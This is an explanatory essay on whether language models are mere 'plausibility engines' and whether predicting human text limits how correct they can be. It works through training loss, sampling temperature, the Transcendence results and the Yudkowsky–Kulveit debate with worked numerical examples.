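# Are language models plausibility engines, and does plausibility limit how correct they can be?

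## What a language model is trained to do, and what "plausible" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of mostly human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its estimates fit that writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Nothing in this first stage of training checks whether the text is true, so many people call the models "plausibility engines", meaning machines that produce what sounds right. Some also infer that a system trained to predict human writing can never be more correct than the people who wrote it. The description could be accurate without implying that limit.

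### The training task

Text enters a model as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters such as commas. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, defines a language model in the strict sense as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a separate program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again. A chatbot adds an outer loop that alternates between the user's words and the machine's.

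Next-token prediction is the task of assigning those probabilities well. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model does this. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token's loss is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

An earlier paper, Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, uses the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text contains this fragment ten times. Nine times the next token is "Neil". Once, because a writer slipped, it is "Buzz" (Buzz Aldrin was second). Three possible models would then have these losses:

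| Probability of "Neil" | Probability of "Buzz" | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, which are nine to one. The model in the bottom row gives the right man a higher probability than his share of the text, so its loss is higher. Truth is absent from the training task in the sense that the loss formula includes the probability of what somebody wrote but has no term for whether they were right.

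Temperature is a setting for the sampling step, which happens after training. At temperature 1, the program draws from the learned probabilities unchanged, so the middle model names Buzz one time in ten. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales, which turns odds of nine to one into eighty-one to one, and "Neil" comes out about 99% of the time. Near 0, "Neil" comes out almost every time. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the probabilities the model learned, so if nine in ten writers had made the mistake, the same low setting would have made the error almost certain.

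Next-token training alone produces a base model, which is awkward to question. Shanahan points out that a question followed directly by its answer is not a very likely piece of text, and that a passage laid out like a play script is much more likely. Developers could therefore get better answers by placing an invisible preface before the user's words to introduce a conversation with "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent". So plausibility always depends on the preceding text, and changing that text can change which answer is probable.

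All later training is called post-training. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and the training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Another uses answers that a program can check. After either, the model's probabilities no longer estimate how people in general would continue a text. Below, unless otherwise noted, "plausible" means probable given the text the model first learned from. A model after post-training may well give its highest probability to something else.

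### Where the label comes from

The phrase "plausibility engine" seems to have no single author, but the idea is as old as ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch post of November 2022, quoted in Santa Clara University's *certainly here is a blog post*, listed among the system's limitations that it sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". A few months later, The Irish Times' *Why chatbots are bound to spout bulls**t* (2023) concluded that ChatGPT deals in plausibility, not truth. In its example, ChatGPT had recommended a supposedly classic, heavily cited article in economic history that does not exist. The column passes on a guess that ChatGPT put the reference together from likely parts: highly cited economics papers often have "theory" and "economic" in their titles, "history" is a natural word to follow "a theory of economic", and Douglass North, a Nobel laureate whom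 economic historians often cite, did write a book with a Robert Thomas.

By 2026 the wording had become a slogan. Bronsdon (2026), in *Why LLMs Are Plausibility Engines, Not Truth Engines*, interviews Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist and chief technology officer of Scaled Cognition, a firm promoting a rival design. According to The AI Report's summary of another interview with him, *The Reliability Problem Holding AI Back* (2026), Klein derives the label from next-token prediction and separately worries that RLHF can train models to tell people what they want to hear. This second worry concerns what pleases raters, so it would arise even if the base model's training text contained no false sentences.

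Lisikh, in *The AI reasoning myth*, uses a cruder label, calling the models "supercharged autocomplete engines". "Stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, is a different criticism. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, explain it as the claim that a model produces strings humans can interpret but has no knowledge of what they mean. They argue that this does not follow from next-word prediction, since a next-word predictor could in principle be sensitive to meaning. They add that real parrots copy sounds without predicting anything.

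### Three claims under one label

Someone who calls a language model a plausibility engine may be making any of these claims, and quite often makes all of them in one breath:

- a claim about training: developers optimised the model to predict text, with no term for truth;
- a claim about mechanism: the model computes its output from surface patterns of wording, without anything like a grasp of the subject;
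- a claim about correctness: there is a limit to how often, or on how hard a question, the output can be right.

Lisikh starts from word prediction, infers that there is "no logic", and concludes that there is an obstacle more scale cannot remove because it is "architectural". The Irish Times goes in two sentences from plausibility to the claim that ChatGPT has no model of the world.

The claim about training is true of base models and rarely disputed. It does not imply the claim about mechanism, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities. Two programs that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, however they work inside. Given the words "three plus three is", one program might have stored the whole sentence and another might add. If anything, the training task favours the program that adds, since it will also do well on sums that the stored sentences lack. Experiments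 on a model's internal computation are needed to find out which kind of program it contains. Knowledge of the training task has been a poor guide, even for experts. In *Large Language Models*, Shanahan recalls a model that could continue a pattern after seeing a few examples, and writes that he would not have anticipated this from so simple an objective.

The claim about correctness also does not follow from the claim about training. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, by Hicks and colleagues, gives the reason in a passage reproduced by Simon Willison's Weblog (2024): "one way of being a likely continuation of a text is by being true". If people are more accurate than chance, true sentences will turn up more often than false ones. The link is causal. Most people who write about the first person on the Moon write "Neil" because Neil Armstrong was the first, and those who get it wrong have no comparable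 common reason to agree with one another. Hicks and colleagues still object that the system has no intention to convey truths, and they grant only that it may do better than chance. How far truth can make a continuation probable depends on how many people have written about the subject and whether their mistakes coincide.

A system can lack understanding and still be correct. A pocket calculator understands nothing about numbers, yet it is better at long division than the engineers who designed it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the strongest defence of the claim about mechanism in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, but they do not argue that the mechanism limits correctness. They coined the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluating whether a claim holds up, and they write that it "does not depend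 on error rates" and persists when a system is factually accurate. Someone who accepts their account can therefore still expect a language model to be right more often than a person would be.

### What "plausible" can mean

In ordinary speech, a plausible event is one that could easily happen, which is not the same as one that people often write about. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that a person breathing is a more plausible event than a person dying, but the phrase "a person dying" is more likely to appear in text, because people seldom report breathing. Still, the plausibility of an event and the likelihood of its description tend to go together. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) compared models' scores with human judgements on about 2,000 sentence pairs, such as an actor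 winning an award and an actor winning a battle, and found that the log probability a model assigns to a sentence is a reliable estimate of how plausible the sentence is.

People also call an explanation plausible when it convinces them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the example of a car that will not start. A chatbot suggests that oil thickens in the cold and makes the engine harder to turn over. This makes sense to the user and feels like the product of reasoning. A well-written falsehood can also be plausible in this sense.

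*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of plausibility within the technical sense, probability given the text. A person's next words depend on what they know and believe, what is true, their mood, and whom they are talking to, among other things. Next-token training collapses all of this into one score, so a continuation can score well for different reasons. It is statistically plausible if surface regularities are enough to explain it, namely which tokens tend to follow or accompany which, and common patterns of syntax. It is plausible by way of meaning if the content of the prompt explains it better than the surface regularities do. Zimmerman and colleagues insist that there is no sharp line between the two, and that they usually favor the same words, which is why text prediction works as well as it does.

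Another of Shanahan's examples is the prompt "The country to the south of Rwanda is". A model could produce "Burundi" from some association between the names or from an internal representation of where the countries lie. The correct answer doesn't show which process produced it. Telling them apart requires prompts for which the two processes would give different answers, and Zimmerman and colleagues build such prompts from descriptions of invented languages. The statement "it produces plausible text" is compatible with both accounts, so critics who mean that a model has only surface statistics to go on have to show that separately.

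### Who defends the label, and who objects

Shanahan's 2022 paper gives the careful version of the defence. He recommends that users and developers keep in mind what the core model does. Someone who types the Moon prompt, or a prompt about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring, is in an important sense asking which words are likely to follow it in the public body of English text. "Neil Armstrong" is a fact about the real world and "the Shire" is a fact about a novel, but there is no difference between them at the level of what the core model does. He also argues that knowing "Burundi" probably comes next is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

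This is sound advice, but in places the paper goes further. It states that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sequences it predicts, because the model has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. That reason supports only the weaker claim that the model cannot check a sentence against the world. The model could still contain an internal signal that correlates with truth, learned from differences between true and false sentences in the text. In his 2024 note, Shanahan retreats from the strong reading. He does not hold that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor, and he wishes he had written that intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. He explains that his subject was when the word "belief" is appropriate. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to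 a pot and see whether it is full of water, and he thinks less caution about the word is needed as developers add images, web search, code execution and finally a robot's body.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues take a stronger position. They describe text generation as a walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens. At each step, the model produces a distribution P(· | c) over the vocabulary, given the context so far, c, and the program samples the next token from it. Temperature and similar settings reshape the distribution but don't introduce anything related to truth. They conclude that true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution and that nothing internal distinguishes them.

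The conclusion does not follow from the formalism. The context c is the entire text so far, and the mathematics does not restrict how the model gets from c to P. A mathematician dictating a proof word by word fits the description too, since each word has some probability given the previous ones. They also write that grounded outputs occur only when the probabilities happen to coincide with the facts. "Happen" implies chance, which is hard to reconcile with the causal link that Hicks and colleagues describe. The paper then lists seven differences between human and machine judgement. Some are clear, such as the machine's lack of a body or of anything at stake. Others, including a complete absence of causal models and of any ability to monitor uncertainty, are empirical claims that only experiments on particular models can settle.

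Quattrociocchi and colleagues and Grzankowski and colleagues disagree about post-training. The former argue that RLHF only adjusts statistical tendencies and gives the model no goals of its own, while the latter argue that it changes what kind of thing the model is. Grzankowski and colleagues compare such a model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for play. WD-40, they say, is still a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody reformulated it for that use. They think a model that developers have optimised to answer questions is like Play-Doh. They add that "it predicts tokens" cannot explain why a system trained on baseball can answer questions about pitchers but not about whisking eggs, since a system trained on baking predicts tokens too. This seems right, but a model made to answer questions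 can still answer them badly. Both groups accept that post-training changes which outputs are probable, which is what matters for correctness.

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that all labels of this kind confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain then organises itself by predicting the next signal from the senses and correcting its errors. Yet a person doing a sum is thinking about neither reproduction nor the next sensation. For AI, the companies play the role of evolution and next-token prediction plays the role of predictive coding, and how the resulting system works inside is again a separate matter. His example is a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how the model predicts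 where a line of text will break. This task is next-token prediction in the most literal sense. The researchers found that the model does it by, in effect, rotating helical curves in a six-dimensional space to compare quantities, which doesn't look like using a table of which token usually follows which.

Alexander's argument shows that we can't infer how a model works from how it was trained, though one good counterexample would have been enough to show this. His positive claim, that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model", has weaker support. A study of line breaks can't establish it for medicine or history, and the rest of his support is analogy. He admits that his comparison with evolution is "slightly off", because it compares the outer level in humans with the inner level in machines. This does little harm to his argument, since replacing evolution with predictive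 coding leaves the conclusion unchanged.

The analogy helps much less with correctness. The world corrects a brain's predictions, and whether a tiger pounces doesn't depend on what anyone has said about tigers. Text corrects a base model's predictions, so if nine in ten writers said Buzz Aldrin was first on the Moon, "Buzz" would be the prediction with the lowest loss. The contrast is less stark than it looks, because plenty of text records what actually happened, such as match results and tide tables, but it still matters to anyone who believes that plausibility limits how correct a model can be. Alexander allows that a mind's strengths and weaknesses may depend on the prediction task that shaped it, but he leaves hallucinations and the difference between tokens and sense data to a later piece.

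## The argument that human text sets a ceiling, and the reply that predicting is harder than writing

The ceiling argument holds that a model trained to predict human text cannot be more correct than the humans who wrote it. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, recalls Google engineers who thought that even enormous neural networks would level off at human ability, because they learn from an internet made by humans. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models.) AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes the belief as common, and its author admits to having long been confused about it. People come to the belief in at least three ways.

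### Three versions of the argument

The shortest version starts from imitation:

1. Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities of what people write.
2. A model that matched them perfectly would answer questions as people do, mistakes included.
3. Real models match them imperfectly, and imperfect matching does not add correct answers.
4. So a language model is at best as correct as the people who wrote its training text.

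Premise 3 is doubtful, because imperfect matching can help or hurt depending on which details the model misses. A student who copies from an answer sheet but fails to copy one of its mistakes ends up closer to the truth.

Another version starts from what text leaves out:

1. The training data consist of text alone.
2. Whether a sentence is true usually depends on something outside the text.
3. A system that receives only text cannot learn how sentences relate to the things outside it.
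4. So the system can favour true sentences only as far as people wrote them more often than false ones.

The first three steps are close to the position of Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, chiefly what speakers intend to convey. Understanding an expression, in their view, means working out the intention behind it.

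Their best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say a lot. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what any of these words refer to, so it can't help her. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the same plea for help, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

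The octopus has never seen a bear, and A and B have never discussed what to do about one. The story doesn't separate these two handicaps, but the second is enough to explain why the octopus has no useful reply. An octopus that had also read every hiking guide in English could probably help A, whether or not it understood her, and anyone can test how useful written advice is by putting her question to a current chatbot. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, whose subject is meaning. They even warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or lying. Their paper supports step 4 only if a system must understand an answer to get it right, and a pocket calculator gets answers right without understanding them.

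They also imagine a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but receives no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Real models' training text does include some outputs, because manuals and programming forums often print a program's output underneath it. That output came from a computer running the code, regardless of what the programmer expected, so the text contains some information about what is true. The dispute has become classroom material. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that students learn Bender and Koller's main contentions and then engage with the natural counter-arguments.

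The remaining version concerns things nobody knows yet:

1. The training text contains only what people have already worked out.
2. A new theorem or scientific discovery is something nobody has worked out.
3. A model cannot learn from its training text what the text does not contain.
4. So a model trained only on human text cannot make discoveries.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the most prominent statement of this view. David Silver led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing programs, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They write that existing human data cannot capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs because these lie beyond current human understanding. As an illustration, they describe an agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of earlier periods.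 Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by spirits, a thousand years ago by God, and three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas. They argue that an agent that cannot do this will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

Premise 3 depends on what it means for a text to contain something. The sum 48,213 + 7,964 may never have appeared in print, but many schoolbooks give the rule for working it out. A theorem that nobody has proved still follows from published axioms. Similarly, Tycho Brahe's records of the positions of Mars contained the evidence for elliptical orbits before Johannes Kepler first inferred them. But nobody could have worked out the spectral lines of hydrogen from the books of 1725, because nobody had measured them yet. So Silver and Sutton's argument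 is strong for facts that require a new observation and weak for unnoticed consequences of what people have already recorded, though some of those consequences can be too hard for a given model to find.

Silver and Sutton are also more cautious than some who cite them. They claim that imitating humans "in isolation" has not achieved, and likely cannot achieve, superhuman intelligence across many important topics. They recommend adding experience. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further by using reinforcement learning with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, published by its investor Sequoia Capital. Sequoia claims only that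 a system trained on human data "may" have fundamental limitations.

### A proof of the imitation version

The imitation version can be made exact. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a form of it as their Proposition 1. Suppose there are k authors, and for every question x, author i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). To produce a piece of training data, someone draws a question, picks one of the authors at random with equal chances, and records that author's answer. The frequencies in the data are then the average of the authors' probabilities:

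f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

The proof has three steps.

1. As in the Moon example, the model with the lowest cross-entropy loss is the one that matches the frequencies, which here is f̄ itself. In general, the expected loss equals a fixed amount, due to the unpredictability of the data, plus a penalty that is zero only if the model's probabilities equal f̄.
2. Give each answer a reward, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is the sum, over all answers, of the answer's probability times its reward. This is a linear function of the probabilities, so averaging the authors' probabilities also averages their expected rewards.
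3. Write R for the expected reward over all the test questions. Then R(f̄) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)]. An average can't be larger than its largest member, so the model can't beat the best author.

Suppose a model is trained on two authors, one who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 50% of the time. Drawing an answer from the model has the same effect as tossing a coin to choose an author and then asking that author. The model is therefore right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. Adding a third author who is right 20% of the time lowers this to about 53%.

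This limit is lower than the popular belief suggests. The Google engineers expected models to reach human ability and stop improving there. In this setting, the model matches the best author only if all the authors are equally good, and otherwise it does worse. If the theorem described actual chatbots, they would answer medical questions about as well as the average person who writes about medicine online.

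But it rests on several assumptions, which Zhang and colleagues state. One is that every author has equal weight on every question, which is unrealistic because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemist and a historian are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, and that a test has equally many questions from both fields.

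| | Chemistry | History | Whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemist | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Historian | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Model, if both write equally about both fields | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model, if each writes nine-tenths of the text in their own field | 86% | 86% | 86% |

In the bottom row, the model is better overall than either author, even though it only reproduces the frequencies in its data. Zhang and colleagues allow for this possibility and leave the analysis to later work. The argument from averages still applies to each individual question. A weighted average of the authors' chances of answering a question correctly cannot exceed the best author's chance on that question, so the model in the bottom row can't get above 90% in either field. This limit is much looser than the original one, since the best author can be a different person for each question.

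The proof also assumes unlimited data in which every possible question occurs. For a question nobody has answered, there are no recorded frequencies to match, so the model's answer depends on how it generalises from other questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails even for chess, where full coverage becomes extremely unlikely after about move 15. They add that extending their theory to reasoning, or to new combinations of familiar elements, would mean giving up the assumption that test conditions match those in training.

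Finally, the proof applies only to sampling at temperature 1 from a model without post-training. Zhang and colleagues proved the limit to show how a model can exceed it when sampled at low temperature, and they trained chess models that outplay every player in their training data. The proof does establish that a base model that has fully succeeded at its training task, when sampled at temperature 1, will reproduce the errors in its training text in proportion to their frequency.

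### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, published his essay a year before this proof. He disputes an assumption that makes the ceiling seem obvious, which is that predicting a piece of text takes no more ability than writing it. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and then asks whether this would take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had.

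One of his examples is a web page that lists numbers in groups of three, each a product of two primes followed by the primes. To write the entry 8,633, 89, 97, whoever made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute with pencil and paper. The predictor sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If it knows only that the smaller factor is one of the 24 primes up to 89, and spreads its probability evenly over them, its loss on 89 is about 3.2 (treating the number as one token). If it can factor 8,633, the loss is 0. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer could still multiply them easily, but no known method would let ordinary computers factor the product in a practical amount of time.

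Another of his examples uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Computing the string is quick, but for a good hash function, recovering the text from it is infeasible. When a page prints the hash before the text, a perfect predictor would have to recover the text from the hash, which the author could not do. If the page printed the text first, the predictor would only need to compute the hash, as the author did.

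Scientific papers are a less artificial case. A scientist writing a results section copies a number from an instrument or a statistics program. To predict that number from the methods, a reader has to know how the experiment would turn out, and perhaps nobody does. News reports are similar, since the reporter writes after the event. These examples also count against the idea that text carries no information about what is true. If the scientist is honest and careful, the number in the results section is what the experiment produced. A model that predicted such numbers better than experts could would have learned something true that the experts had not worked out.

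People may also spend hours or days polishing a passage that the model has to predict with one pass through its layers per token.

Yudkowsky's last main example is human error. A model is trained to predict the mistakes people make, which doesn't require it to be mistaken in the same way. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors that person will make. Making those errors on stage doesn't show that she is as error-prone as the person she is playing.

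The actress example also shows how Yudkowsky and Zhang and colleagues can both be right. A model trained on the two authors who are right 90% and 50% of the time could be able to work out every correct answer and still, to minimise its loss, give wrong answers as often as they do. Its sampled answers would then be right 70% of the time. The theorem limits how often those answers are right, while Yudkowsky's examples concern the ability needed to assign the probabilities. That ability can make the answers more accurate only if a further step, such as a different prompt, a lower temperature or post-training, stops the model from reproducing the authors' mistakes.

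Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, proposed such a step in a 2023 interview when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the ceiling argument to him. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who write. Yudkowsky also credits him with the remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow". Sutskever said one could ask a model that predicts this well what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Perhaps no such person exists, he added, but a good enough model might be able to extrapolate from people who do exist. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

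This is possible, but it is the weakest part of his argument. Training corrects a model's guesses about real authors by comparing them with what those authors wrote. No such text exists for a person wiser than any author, so nothing ensures that the model extrapolates in the right direction. It might as easily produce a pompous imitation of wisdom, which is common on the internet. Sutskever himself said that the method should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Speaking to Patel again in November 2025, he said that current models generalise inadequately. He was discussing the gap between test scores and practical usefulness, but predicting what an imagined wiser person would say also depends on generalisation.

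### What the objections leave standing

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that the task of predicting internet text does not imply a cap at human-level intelligence. But he disputed Yudkowsky's further claim that the task is harder than being a human, which Yudkowsky called a "naked mathematical truth". Kulveit wrote that human brains also minimise errors in predicting what the senses will deliver, a comparison that Astral Codex Ten makes too. With unlimited resources, he argued, that task would be about as general and difficult as predicting text. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data analysis behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which amounts to predicting the readings of an enormous machine.

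Kulveit argues that a system's limits matter more than the difficulty of its task. Brains and language models both have limited resources, which they have to use where doing so reduces prediction error most. Pressure to do better at a task is a poor guide to what a system will learn. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but the prize doesn't make them able to do it.

He applied this to the actress as well. Some human errors are random, and predicting each one would be like predicting the lottery. Others are systematic, and the simplest way to predict those is often to copy the process that produces them. A model that did so would have learned to make the mistake itself, rather than to imitate it from a better understanding. Yudkowsky's example shows that a system can predict errors accurately without being prone to them, but making the errors itself may well take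 up less of a network's limited capacity.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrated the point about difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that plays at random still wins a third of the time, so the fact that a task has no upper limit on difficulty doesn't show that a program doing it is highly capable.

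Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a human would say, or through the human reasoning it predicts. The loss function alone does not settle this. He proposed testing it by having a model forecast the outcome of a news story in two ways, first by naming the outcome directly and then by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about what will happen next. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do in humans. Christiano thought that each method was better in some respects, and that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. He expected models to become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before then. A practical ceiling is therefore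 still possible, because a model whose best results come from reproducing human reasoning may have trouble going far beyond it, even though its training task has no such limit.

A commenter called titotal asked what would happen if a future GPT were trained on every human chess game but no computer games. titotal thought it would learn to model the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, and would lose badly to Stockfish, a chess program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the details. If the game records name the winner before listing the moves, a user can start the prompt with a statement that White wins and let the model continue with the moves.

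A small calculation partly supports Shlomi's argument. Suppose players in some position choose equally often between two moves, and White wins 60% of the time after one and 30% after the other. Among the games White won, the better move is then twice as common, so a perfect predictor given that White wins would assign it a probability of 67% instead of 50%. The outcome signals move quality without any player having to supply that information. Shlomi believed a good enough predictor would reach superhuman play in this way. That is a much bigger step, since it would have to predict which moves lead to wins in positions humans have never reached. According to titotal, this would still be pattern-matching on human games, though titotal didn't rule out in the same comment that a future GPT could beat the best human.

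Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he was answering people who think imitating human text cannot make an AI smarter than the text, not ranking two tasks by how hard they are to perform perfectly. On a page that reproduces *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* with later reviews, one defender restates the clarified claim as saying that the training task keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. Another notes that the same is true of practically any task, including calculating digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant it this way. A less friendly reviewer accused him of boldly claiming that the model's task is harder than a human's, then retreating under pressure to the safer claim that being human isn't enough to do the model's task perfectly.

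The safe claim, that human ability is not always enough to predict human text, defeats the ceiling argument in its simplest form, and the list of hashes is an example. But no model will ever learn to make the predictions in Yudkowsky's clearest examples, and he concedes that GPT is not going to factor large numbers. In more realistic cases, such as predicting results sections, a model might improve on experts, but experiments would have to show whether it does. Such passages are also a small part of the training text, so a network of limited size may lower its loss more easily by learning other things. The reply removes a reason to believe in a ceiling, but it doesn't show that any particular model will rise above it.

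The same reviewer thought the question of whether human text limits a model trained only to predict it had become academic by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data, RLHF and other kinds of training. That is true of commercial products, but the question still matters for explaining the origin of the abilities that later training builds on.

### Humans at the same task

Researchers can directly test one part of the dispute, whether people predict ordinary text as well as language models do. Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments on this in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), using text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They measured top-1 accuracy, which is how often the token ranked most likely is the one that comes next. They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A predictor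 that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

People did consistently worse than the models on both measures, although some earlier writers had claimed that humans were better at the task. The models included GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small even in 2022. The result shows that a model trained only on human writing can predict it better than people can, so in that narrow sense models had already passed the human ceiling before ChatGPT appeared.

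The comparison reveals little about correctness, though. GPT-2-large is a larger version of models that could barely stay on topic for a page, and nobody would have relied on it for medical advice. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the comparison may be confounded, because language models can store more general knowledge than a person can. A model trained on thousands of football reports will predict the next one well without being any better at reasoning. The paper adds that next-token predictors could score well on this task and still be poor at planning.

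Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, explained how a model could be so good at predicting text and yet so unimpressive at the tasks people care about. In the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", someone testing the model's knowledge will look only at whether it continues with "Kenya". The training loss gives just as much weight to predicting "rainy" after "It was a" and "capital" after "the". A model can therefore become much better than people at predicting words like these and still name the wrong country.

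## How a model can outperform every author of its training data

Zhang and colleagues say a model achieves transcendence when it scores higher on a test than the best single source of its training data. In the setting they analysed, a base model sampled at temperature 1 can't do this, because it reproduces the mistakes in its training data as often as the authors made them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes to transcendence. In denoising, the authors make different mistakes, which cancel out. In selection, people write mostly about what they know, so the text on a subject comes largely from those who understand it. In generalisation, the model combines facts from different authors to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

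### Denoising as a vote

If a base model has matched the frequencies in its data, its most probable answer to a question is the one that authors gave most often. Sampling at a temperature near 0 therefore works like an election in which the answer with the most votes wins, even if it gets well under half of them. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so at a temperature of 0.1, an answer that was twice as probable as the next becomes about a thousand times as probable. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most common answer approaches 1, unless several answers tie for first and split the probability equally.

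Zhang and colleagues use this to simplify the problem. Their Proposition 2 states that a model beats its best author at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most common answer would beat that author. They then describe two cases in which it would.

In Proposition 3, a single author knows every answer but sometimes replies at random. If that happens 30% of the time and there are ten possible answers, the author is right 73% of the time (random replies are occasionally correct) and gives each wrong answer 3% of the time. A model trained on this author and sampled near temperature 0 is always right. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) makes a related assumption that in mathematics and code, the source worth imitating may be nearly deterministic even though the examples drawn from it are noisy. It uses this assumption to explain why plain copying often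 does worse than methods in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts.

In Proposition 4, each author is always right in one field and guesses at random everywhere else. If ten authors each know a different field and every question has a hundred possible answers, one author knows the answer to any given question and the other nine guess. The correct answer gets 10.9% of the votes and each wrong answer gets 0.9%, so the author who knows the answer outvotes the nine who guess. On a test that covers the fields evenly, each author is right about 11% of the time, while the model gets everything right.

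Both results depend on wrong answers being scattered. Suppose that on one question 20% of authors are right and the other 80% divide evenly among sixteen wrong answers, at 5% each. On another question, 40% are right and the other 60% share one false belief. The chance of a correct answer then changes with temperature as follows:

| Temperature | 20% right, errors scattered | 40% right, one shared error |
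| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The authors in the right-hand column are twice as accurate, but lowering the temperature reduces the model's accuracy from 40% to 0. A vote corrects errors that people make separately, such as slips in arithmetic, and amplifies errors they share, such as popular myths. The TruthfulQA benchmark was built to catch these shared errors.

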